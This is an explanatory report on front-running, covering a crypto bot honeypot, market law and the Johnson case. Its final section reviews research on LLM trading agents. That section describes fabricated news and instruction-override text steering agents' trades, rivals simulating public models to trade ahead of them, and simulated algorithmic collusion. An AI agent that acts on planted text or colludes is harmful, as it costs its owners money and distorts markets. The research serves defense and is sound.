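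### Small profits that emptied JaredFromSubway

The JaredFromSubway bot carried out an estimated 70 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum, according to *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026), a report by the blockchain security company Blockaid. On June 20, 2026, the bot lost about $7.5 million through trades that had each made it a small profit.

The attacker exploited the way traders pay smart contracts. To pay in tokens, a trader usually permits a contract to take up to a stated amount from the trader's balance. This permission lasts until the contract uses it up or the trader revokes it.

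The attacker created 66 contracts that imitated well-known tokens, including wrapped ether (WETH), a tradable version of ether. The attacker also created pools in which trading the imitations looked profitable. In an early trade, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603, a profit of roughly $2. During the trade, it also gave the attacker's contracts permission to take real WETH, but they did not use that permission.

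From that trade the attacker learned that the bait worked, much as the two Norwegians had learned the Timber Hill robot's rule from their first trades. The attacker then raised the amounts, and the bot's permissions for each contract grew from about 0.007 WETH to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1 and finally 92.16 WETH. According to Blockaid, the bot granted 423 permissions in 42 transactions. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that this took 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes.

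About six blocks after the last bait, a single transaction used the open permissions to take 1,475 WETH and $4.9 million in two dollar-pegged tokens, with no further action needed from the bot.

All of these trades would have passed a simulation that compares the trader's balances before and after a trade, because the profits were real. The simulation would also have shown the open permissions if the bot had been programmed to look for them. Granting a permission for 0.6 WETH to earn 0.001 WETH is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below about 0.2 percent, and the bot had no information about the contracts it was dealing with. It could have protected itself by canceling any trade that left a permission open at the end.

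Blockaid recommends its own product, which blocks permissions for contracts the company has flagged as malicious, and claims it would have stopped the first permission. But Blockaid says only that it flagged the contracts before the final theft, and by then the bot may already have granted most of the permissions. A list of approved contracts would have worked from the start, but it would also have kept the bot from trading new tokens.

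The bot's operator sent the attacker a message through the blockchain that began "Well played" and asked for 2,150 ETH back, about half the loss. The operator threatened legal action if the attacker did not pay within 48 hours. A prosecutor might find it easier to identify a false statement here than in the brothers' case, because the fake tokens returned names such as "Wrapped Ether". The prosecutor would still have to show that the bot's program relied on the names.

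### Keeping an order out of the public queue

Ordinary users can hide their trades from sandwich bots, but every method requires them to trust somebody.

| Defense | Who can read the order early | What the user relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private submission | The service and the builders it uses | None of them leaks the order or trades on it |
| Batch auction | The operator and the firms competing to fill orders | They run the auction honestly and find good prices |
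| Encrypted queue | Nobody, unless enough key holders collude | Too few collude, and enough take part to unlock the orders |

Services such as Flashbots Protect and MEV Blocker send a user's transaction straight to block builders, bypassing the mempool. BTC-ECHO points out that this shifts the risk to a few third parties. In the 2023 attack, for example, the sandwich bots had sent their bundles privately but lost their money when a relay released the contents to a malicious validator.

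Flashbots has also disclosed that status page data for its Protect service inadvertently revealed some transaction details, including the sender, the recipient and the amount of ether. If a user was buying tokens with ether, those details could reveal the exchange and the size of the order, but not which token. Like an investor in a dark pool, the user can't easily check who has seen the order. The order also becomes public if the network drops a published block that contains it, which happened more often after the 2023 patches.

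In a batch auction, the method Budish and his coauthors proposed for stock exchanges, everyone in a batch trades at one price, so going first within it brings no advantage. Suppose the bot and the victim each spend 10 ETH in the same batch in the pool above. Each gets 9,804 tokens, so the victim loses about 1 percent instead of 2. If the bot could then sell to the pool before anyone else traded, it would still make 0.099 ETH, half of what the sandwich earned. But it would have to wait for the next batch, where other sellers could take that profit.

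The operator of a batch auction usually receives the orders directly, so a bot may not know about the user's purchase in time to join the batch. But the operator and the firms that compete to fill the orders do know about it. Competition between these firms helps the user only if several of them bid for her trade and don't coordinate.

In an encrypted queue, users submit encrypted transactions, and validators fix their order before anyone can read them. One design splits the decryption key among a group. If any seven of ten key holders can unlock the transactions, seven could collude to read every order early, and four could stop all trading by staying away. Requiring nine would make collusion harder, but two absences could then stop trading.

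Even if the key holders are honest, an observer may be able to see who sent an encrypted transaction and when. Encryption also stops protecting a trade once it has gone through. A fund that splits a large purchase into many transactions therefore still has to prevent observers from using the first few to predict the rest.

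## The legal line between front-running and lawful anticipation

In the United States and Europe, a trader can usually predict a fund's next order from its earlier trades and legally trade ahead of it, but a broker who makes the same trades after reading the fund's instructions is breaking the law. Legality depends mostly on how the trader learned of the order and whether the trader deceived anyone, and much less on how predictable the order was or how much the fund lost.

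### What a broker may do with a client's order

The main rule for US brokers is FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*. A broker with important non-public information about an imminent block trade, generally one of 10,000 shares or more, may not trade the same security first. The rule also covers options and other derivatives, so the broker may not buy call options on the stock first either.

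Brokers can't avoid the front-running rule by splitting the order either. If the whole order could move the market, it still counts as a block when the broker executes it in small pieces. Information about the order also counts as non-public until the last piece has traded and appeared in the public trade reports. A broker halfway through buying 100,000 shares for a client therefore can't argue that the information is already public because the first 50,000 have been reported.

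Some trading ahead of a block trade is legal. A desk with no access to information about the block can trade as usual. A broker may buy shares to help fill the client's order if the client consents and the broker minimizes any harm to the client. The broker can obtain consent by sending a letter that explains how it handles orders, and may assume that a client who doesn't object has agreed.

A broker can break the rule without trading for their own account. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* describes a broker who told customers about coming block trades, and the customers placed 111 orders ahead of them. The broker earned $127,549 in commissions on those orders, while eleven institutions lost about $71,000 through worse prices. The broker accepted an 18-month suspension and a $7,500 fine, and had to give up money earned from the scheme.

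### Pending orders as inside information in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, bans trading on inside information. That includes precise, non-public information about a client's pending orders if it would be likely to move the price significantly.

This part of the definition originally applied only to people responsible for executing orders, according to Clifford Chance's *Listing Act changes to EU Market Abuse Regulation* (2024). Since December 2024 it has covered anyone who knows about the pending order (Traynor, *Listing Act Part 2 Market Abuse Changes*, 2024). The amended text also covers what people learn by managing a fund or a firm's own account (European Union, 2024). A fund may still carry out its own trading plans, but an employee who knows about them can't buy first for herself.

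The ban covers someone with no connection to the client if he knows, or ought to know, that he has inside information. If he has shares on offer and withdraws them because somebody tells him about a large buyer, that counts as insider dealing even though he has placed no new order.

The EU regulation lets market makers and other counterparties do their normal business, but its introductory text says this freedom doesn't extend to front-running. The same text says that research and estimates based on public data are not "per se" inside information.

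### The SEC's view of order anticipation

The SEC's 2010 consultation paper draws a similar line between anticipating orders and misusing a client's instructions. It also distinguishes anticipation from an ordinary search for someone to trade with. A pension fund that wants to buy and finds a large seller will buy from it, and both benefit. An anticipator who finds the same seller will sell before it does, just as he would buy ahead of a large buyer.

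The SEC acknowledged that order anticipation could be harmful, quoting a 2003 textbook by Larry Harris that calls order anticipators "parasitic traders". But it proposed no ban, and asked whether any rule could stop them without also restricting strategies that help long-term investors.

### Mark Johnson and Cairn's pounds

These distinctions are easiest to apply when a broker clearly works for the client. In currency markets, a bank often sells to the client from its own account. The central question in *United States v. Johnson*, the prosecution of a senior HSBC trader, was what such a bank may do with its knowledge of the client's order.

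In October 2011, the oil and gas company Cairn Energy asked nine banks how to convert the proceeds of a sale worth about $4 billion into pounds. It chose HSBC, where Mark Johnson was global head of currency trading. Cairn eventually decided to buy at the 3 p.m. "fix", a benchmark rate that averages the trades made in the minute around that time. HSBC would charge no fee and try to profit by buying the pounds for less than the fix, so it had to do much of its buying before 3 p.m.

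The arrangement gave HSBC a reason to push the rate up, a practice traders call ramping the fix. On an order for 2.25 billion pounds, each extra cent costs the client $22.5 million, and the bank gains on every pound it has already bought.

The details come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Johnson v. United States* (2025). The public knew that Cairn would need pounds, but the company kept the time and the exact amount secret, even from HSBC. On December 7, Cairn ordered 1.2 billion pounds at 1:56 p.m. and raised the order to about 2.25 billion at 2:28. By then Johnson and several colleagues had been buying pounds for the bank's own account, some of them shortly after he sent a message about leaving his watch in a hotel, in which prosecutors said "watch" was a code word.

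Six minutes before the fix, HSBC still needed 1.2 billion pounds. Johnson told a colleague that Cairn would "squeal" if the rate went above $1.5730. It had been about $1.5630 when Cairn first called. HSBC bought the rest in those six minutes, and the pound reached its high for the day at 3 p.m. The bank made about $7 million. When Cairn complained, Johnson's colleague said Russia's central bank had been buying too.

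Prosecutors gave the jury two theories of wire fraud. Under the misappropriation theory, Johnson owed Cairn a duty of trust and secretly used its confidential order to make money for HSBC. Under the right-to-control theory, he misled Cairn about how the bank would trade, which deprived the company of information it needed to control its own assets.

Johnson's defense was that HSBC was Cairn's counterparty, not its agent. The contract stated that neither side was the other's fiduciary, meaning neither was bound to act in the other's interest. A bank that has promised to deliver 2.25 billion pounds also has to buy some early, or it risks a sudden jump in the price.

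In 2017 the jury convicted Johnson on nine counts without stating which theory it had accepted. He received two years in prison and a $300,000 fine. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2019 on the right-to-control theory alone, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that theory in another case. The trial judge still denied Johnson's petition to overturn his conviction, reasoning that the jury would have convicted him of misappropriation anyway. On July 17, 2025, after Johnson had served his sentence, the Second Circuit reversed that decision and ordered the trial court to grant the petition.

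Judge Calabresi's opinion found two weaknesses in the misappropriation case. First, when a contract rules out a fiduciary duty, a court must presume that none exists unless very strong evidence shows otherwise. Second, it was unclear that Johnson had misused the order. A currency dealer has to keep trading and has to buy before a large fix, whereas someone with inside information about a company can stay out of its shares. Prosecutors therefore needed to show that HSBC had used the information abnormally, but their own evidence was that the trader who bought the pounds had done so as he normally would.

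The ruling doesn't clear HSBC's conduct. The judges thought there was a strong inference that Johnson had ramped the fix on purpose, and accepted that a reasonable jury might have convicted him of misappropriation. They reversed because they gravely doubted that his jury had convicted him on that basis. According to Bracewell (2025), lawyers nevertheless read the decision as a sign that dealers who buy ahead of a client's large trade to hedge it may owe that client no fiduciary duty.

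For a company in Cairn's position, the contract matters more than the criminal law. HSBC had also offered to act as Cairn's agent for a commission. The Second Circuit noted that, under that arrangement, trading ahead for the bank's own profit would have been illegal front-running.

### One fund and four traders

The hypothetical fund buys 100,000 shares in ten slices and pays $2,000 more because another trader bought 20,000 shares first. The law treats that early buyer differently depending on who he is. The fourth trader below changes the fund's behavior instead of predicting it.

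| Trader | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fund's broker, who has read the order | Illegal | Illegal |
| A stranger who infers the order from public trades | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| A stranger who pays a trading venue for data | Depends on the data and on what the venue promised | Illegal if the data reveal clients' pending orders |
| A stranger whose real trades provoke the fund's program | Depends on proof of manipulation | Probably manipulation, unless he can justify it |

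The broker's case is simple because the order is well over 10,000 shares, the client has not consented, and the broker is putting its own profit first.

The stranger in the second row noticed on earlier days that the fund trades at regular intervals, and bought ahead of its next purchase. He owes the fund no duty and has not misappropriated its information. In Europe, the words "per se" leave a little room for doubt about whether estimates from public data can be inside information. But the exceptions mentioned there concern material such as research whose publication the market routinely expects, which is very different from a private guess about somebody's next order.

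When a stranger pays a venue for information, the legality depends on what he buys. US exchanges may sell detailed data feeds to their customers, provided they don't send them the data sooner than they send it to the operators of the consolidated public feed. Using such a feed is legally no different from watching public trades. A venue that sold a list of its clients' hidden orders would probably have misled those clients, as the operators of several US dark pools did. In Europe it would also have unlawfully disclosed inside information, and the buyer would be guilty of insider dealing if he ought to have known that the list was inside information.

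In the US, the venue would be an easier target than the buyer. To charge the buyer with misappropriation, a prosecutor would have to tie him to a breach of duty toward the fund. After Johnson's case, a contract that denies any such duty would be a serious obstacle. It would also be hard to show that anyone was deceived if the venue had told its clients plainly that it sold their order data.

Now suppose the fund's program buys a fixed percentage of market volume. The fourth trader buys 20,000 shares, then makes a burst of small trades to raise volume, so the program buys faster and pushes up the price. He then sells his shares to the program at the higher price. Every trade is real, and all he needs to know about the fund's order is the program's rule.

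### Manipulation through real trades

The US spoofing ban doesn't apply to him, because he never meant to cancel his orders. Securities law also bans manipulation more generally, and the SEC has applied that ban to a similar scheme. Some firms guarantee customers the best public price up to a certain number of shares. If the best bid is $20.00, a trader can bid $20.05 for 100 shares and then sell 5,000 to such a firm at $20.05, for $250 more than he would have received at $20.00. The 2010 paper describes this kind of scheme and cites a 2006 decision against a trader named Terrance Yoshikawa, in which the SEC found similar conduct manipulative.

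That precedent resembles the Timber Hill trades, which used small orders to move an automatically set price and a large order to profit from the change. US prosecutors have had more trouble outside regulated securities markets, because judges in the Eisenberg and Ethereum cases found no false statement to support the wire fraud charges.

Like Norway's older law, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans trades that are likely to give misleading signals or secure artificial prices. The regulator need not prove that the trader intended either effect. The EU's examples of how to create a misleading signal include algorithmic orders that start or strengthen a trend. To escape this ban, the trader must show both that the trade had a legitimate reason and that it conformed to a market practice the regulator has formally accepted.

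Regulators decide whether to accept a practice partly by asking how transparent it is and whether other traders have time to react. The two Norwegians would have struggled to meet either criterion. The court acquitted them because of an unwritten limit to criminal law, not because of the wording of the ban.

The European text, read literally, would also catch a pension fund that splits a purchase to hide its size. Judge Webster saw this problem in the Norwegian law. Authorities avoid this absurd result by considering the trader's purpose. When Norway's finance ministry upheld the fine for 196 tiny share purchases, it relied on its finding that the investor had no real wish to own the shares. In practice, Europe and the US differ more over who has to explain the trades than over what manipulation is. A US prosecutor must prove manipulation or deceit, while a European trader whose orders distorted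 the price may have to justify them.

The EU has since refined its list of warning signs. According to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*, changes effective August 5, 2026 clarify that a significant position can consist of pending orders or other exposure to the price, as well as existing holdings. Surveillance staff therefore have to check more than the shares a trader already owns.

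### Whether the line is arbitrary

The fund loses the same $2,000 whether its broker read the order, a stranger worked it out or a venue sold it. Critics say that if the law exists to protect investors, it should focus on that loss. The objection is harder to dismiss because the European Union itself justifies its ban on insider dealing partly by the need to put investors on an "equal footing". A household saver can hardly be on an equal footing with a firm that runs pattern-recognition software next to the exchange's computers.

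One reply is that a fund has to tell its broker what to buy, whereas it doesn't have to tell strangers anything and can make its orders harder to recognize. If brokers could trade on their instructions, funds would reveal less to them or spread their orders over more of them, and execution would get worse for everyone. This is a good reason to restrain brokers, but it doesn't explain why strangers should be free to do the same damage.

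Another reply is that people need a reward for gathering information. The SEC's paper cites a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that people will stop spending money on information if they earn nothing from it. If analyzing public data became risky, prices would become less accurate. This argument fits company research better than order detection, because copying an informed fund reduces the reward for its research.

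The most convincing defense of the line is that a ban on anticipation would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to prove that a program had predicted an order and not just a price, which even researchers with detailed trading records have struggled to do. A broker's misconduct is easier to prove because there are records of when the order arrived, who could see it and what they traded next. But even with such records and recorded phone calls, prosecutors in Johnson's case could not clearly separate a bank's hedging from its exploitation of a client. A ban on anticipation would raise the same difficulty for almost every short-term trader.

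## What the market record suggests for publicly available AI agents

In most of the market cases, exploiters learned a program's rule by watching it trade or by trading against it. A rival may not need to do either with an AI agent, a program that prompts a large language model (LLM) for decisions and carries them out. If anyone can query or download the model, a rival can give it the same prompts before the agent makes its first trade.

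Publicly available AI agents already handle real orders. Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* and found that 17 could trade with no mandatory human step. None of the studies of trading agents discussed below had a rival run a copy of an agent's model to trade ahead of it, so the following comparison is inferred from the market cases.

| | Trading programs in the market cases | Agent on a publicly available model |
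| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of probing | Exploiters often risked money, and the target could see their trades | Cents per test, and the agent's owner sees nothing |
| Access to the decision rule | Mostly inferred from trades, except on Ethereum | The model is available, but the software around it may not be |
| Private information | Order size, deadline, price limit | Instructions, limits, memory, current holdings |
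| Randomness | Added on purpose | Built into most models, but measurable |
| Correction | By the owner, who could change the program | Split between the owner and the model's developer |

### What a rival learns from a copy

Testing a copy of a publicly available agent costs very little. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 416 recorded trading situations. Running Qwen3.7-plus, one of the cheaper models, on all of them cost $8.25, or about two cents each. By contrast, the Norwegian day traders had to risk their own money to learn the Timber Hill robot's rule.

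But the model is only part of an agent's decision rule. Barton and colleagues studied two fleets of trading agents run by the company they work for. The agents' owners set preferences such as risk tolerance on a scale of one to five and could add written instructions. In the fleet that traded futures, mostly in practice accounts, differences between individual agents accounted for 60 percent of the variation in borrowing. Agents' choices also depended on what the software showed the model. Its list of top gainers ended at the third-ranked asset, which agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose as the fourth.

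A rival could learn some of this from public documents. According to Wang and Saxena's options study, how the prompts, tools and safeguards work is public for most of the systems. An outsider still can't see an owner's private instructions or the agent's memory and holdings. But if an agent with fixed rules does most of the trading in one contract, others can use public trade reports to work out what triggers its trades.

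Correcting a losing AI agent may take longer than correcting Timber Hill's robot, whose owner could rewrite the program. The owner of an AI agent often can't change the model, and the developer, who can, doesn't see the losses. Changing the agent's instructions may not be enough. Barton and colleagues describe an agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and cited that strategy three weeks later. A loss limit would help even before anyone found the fault, but only 4 of the 22 options systems that could place orders calculated and enforced a maximum loss before each trade.

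### Why random answers give little protection

An LLM usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same question can lead to different decisions. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. In Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a stock-trading agent at a temperature near zero made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs. Barton and colleagues ran models at a higher temperature, gave them each situation three times and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90 to 95 percent.

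Because of this variation, a rival cannot be sure what the agent will do next, but can estimate the odds of each choice by running the model many times. Suppose that after a certain news report an agent may buy 100,000 shares, sell 100,000 or do nothing. The rival runs a copy 400 times on the same report, which costs $8 at two cents a run. The copy buys in 240 runs, does nothing in 100 and sells in 60, so the agent's true chance of buying is probably within five percentage points of 60 percent.

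In the earlier invented market, a trader who bought 20,000 shares first made $1,800 if a purchase of 100,000 followed, lost $200 if nothing did and lost $2,200 if a sale did. The rival's average profit is therefore

0.60 × $1,800 − 0.25 × $200 − 0.15 × $2,200 = $700

He loses money 40 percent of the time, but comes out ahead over many such trades.

Random choices protect a crowd of agents even less. If 1,000 agents use this model and each trades 100 shares independently, their net purchases average about 45,000 shares and fall between 40,000 and 50,000 about 97 percent of the time. The early buyer still makes an average of $700, but he earns between $600 and $800 on nearly every trade.

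Private instructions protect the agent better. Suppose its owner might have told it to bet against such reports, and that with this instruction it would sell 60 percent of the time and buy 15 percent. The early buyer would lose $1,100 on average if the owner had given the instruction, so to expect a profit he has to be more than 61 percent sure that the owner didn't. He also has to finish his runs before the agent trades, which is easiest if he wrote the news report himself.

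*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) addresses a similar problem in general terms. It distinguishes the case where a simulated player can randomize unpredictably from the "much stronger" assumption that simulation reveals the player's actual choice.

### Whether agents on shared models act alike

Barton and colleagues' other fleet had 3,505 agents, all using one model that anyone can download. They traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' money for 21 days in early 2026. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on a scale from zero to one. But the agents also shared software and had only 12 tokens to choose from, so the model may not have caused the crowding.

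The company also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. This count is weaker evidence because the fleet averaged nearly 100 actions every ten minutes.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its value. The rest of their trading was more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This result is less certain than one based on 21 independent comparisons, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs.

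*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found less variety among agents than among people. In its experimental markets, the agents' final portfolios varied less in value than those of human traders.

Using several models doesn't guarantee varied orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put 15 agents in a simulated market, five from each of three model families, and changed only the wording of company news. When a layoff announcement included explanations, agents using the Mistral model traded at 75 percent of opportunities instead of 14 percent. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, and the 15 agents together switched from selling to buying.

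In a follow-up with six other events, adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts again changed which families traded. But when the researchers repeated the test with differently worded texts, the same families gained in only three of the six events. The study doesn't discuss front-running, but its results suggest that a rival would have to test the exact text that the agents will read.

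### Steering agents with planted information

The Timber Hill traders and those who baited Ethereum bots created the conditions that triggered a program's response. Traders could do the same to an LLM agent that reads the news by fabricating stories. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of runs, while text that tried to override its instructions did so in only 14 percent.

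Wang and Saxena explain that the agent was following its instructions to treat news as evidence. Two short false reports changed its decision on every stock in every run. A larger model resisted some kinds of false information but not invented facts. The attack's success rate fell to 9 percent when several agents reported to one that made the decision, but was 74 percent when the agents debated one another.

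A person who couldn't check a report of a chief executive's arrest might sell too. Wang and Saxena worry more that many agents would react to the same post at once. They infer this from how consistently one agent behaved.

Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which AI agents replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had an accurate estimate of a stock's value, prices became more accurate as the share of agents rose. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions.

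In another simulation, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that a few hundred agents that made decisions the way three LLMs did could cause and amplify flash crashes. The exchange's trading pause missed these crashes, but a faster response system combined with hard limits outside the model stopped them.

### What regulators say about shared models

Regulators have focused on risks to the financial system rather than losses to individual owners. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. Li and Bandyopadhyay report that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised similar concerns in 2024 about correlated behavior and dependence on a few model providers.

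A year later, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms hadn't yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. She said the Bank is working on simulations of when trading agents might herd. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's November assessment considered many agents responding to similar information.

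*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) applies the same worry to household savings. It studies millions of clients who might sell together because their advice agents use the same few models, even if the clients own different investments.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned that trading agents could behave collusively, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The best-known research on this is Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders had private information and used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and learning from the profits. They earned more than they would have in competition, without agreeing, communicating or intending to collude.

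Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways trading algorithms can collude. They may learn a strategy in which certain price moves trigger punishment for a trader who deviates from the usual pattern, or they may all learn the same bias. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and there was none. That is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't account for the algorithms' profits.

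The result doesn't carry over directly to LLM agents. Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms learned their strategies by repeatedly playing the same market game, whereas an LLM agent starts with tendencies from its training. But the result suggests that predictability can benefit algorithms that adapt to one another, at other traders' expense.

### Which market defenses would carry over

Researchers have tested only a few of these defenses for LLM agents, and how well the rest would work is an inference from the market record.

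Randomizing whether to buy or sell is expensive because the two choices are not almost interchangeable, as the slots were in the slot game. Suppose the agent in the example still does nothing a quarter of the time. To remove the early buyer's profit, it could buy no more than 42.5 percent of the time and would have to sell at least 32.5 percent of the time, even though its model rates buying as the better trade. Randomizing only the time and size of child orders is cheaper, but a trader who expects the whole purchase can still buy ahead of it. The source of randomness also has to be secret, or a rival with the same model and inputs may reproduce the exact choice.

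Hiding an agent's orders from people who watch trading data doesn't stop a rival from predicting them from public news. To prevent that, the owner has to keep the agent's instructions secret, and the instructions have to differ from the software's default settings enough to change the agent's trades. Even then, a rival who can tell which past trades were the agent's can gradually infer the instructions from them.

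The trusted intermediary is often the company that hosts the model. It can receive the agent's instructions, holdings and latest decision, much as a broker receives a parent order. The agent's owner needs strict limits on who can see this information and a way to check that the company enforces them. Clients of several dark pools lacked these protections. An owner can avoid the intermediary by running a downloaded model privately, but rivals can download the same model.

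A speed bump like IEX's would not stop someone who ran the model the night before. Batch auctions help only if the rival and the agent trade in the same batch. Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents made a decision about every five minutes, so if auctions took place every 100 milliseconds, a rival reacting to the same news could have bought many batches earlier. Auctions several minutes apart would remove that advantage, but they wouldn't stop someone who had bought before the news came out.

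Announcing trades in advance is the only defense that a public model might make easier. If an owner published the agent's instructions and inputs, anyone could run the model and check that the order followed from public data rather than private information. The owner would also have to commit to the trade. Otherwise, the owner could announce a purchase and then sell to the people who bought ahead of it. Announcing would still be a bad idea for an agent with valuable private information.

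### When being predictable helps

The market record may be a poor guide to agents that do other kinds of business. Trading ahead of an order is close to zero-sum, since the early buyer profits at the fund's expense. Many other dealings benefit both sides and often depend on each side knowing what the other will do.

Suppose a buyer's agent has to pay $100 in advance for goods that are worth $150 to the buyer and cost the seller $80 to supply. If the seller's agent ships with probability p, the buyer's average gain is

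150p − 100

so it should pay only if p is above two-thirds. If it runs the seller's model many times and finds that it ships 95 percent of the time, it can pay with confidence, and both sides gain. A seller whose behavior nobody could predict might not make the sale at all.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyzes situations in which one agent can pay to simulate another. It examines whether simulation could help establish trust when both sides choose their best strategies. The 2024 paper on unpredictable randomization cites Oesterheld's work showing that simulation can lead to cooperation between agents that can read each other's code.

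The same simulation could also reveal that the seller would accept $81, so the seller wants its agent to be predictable about delivery but not about price. The seller could use a well-known model and put its lowest acceptable price in the agent's private instructions, though the agent might still reveal that price by how it bargains.
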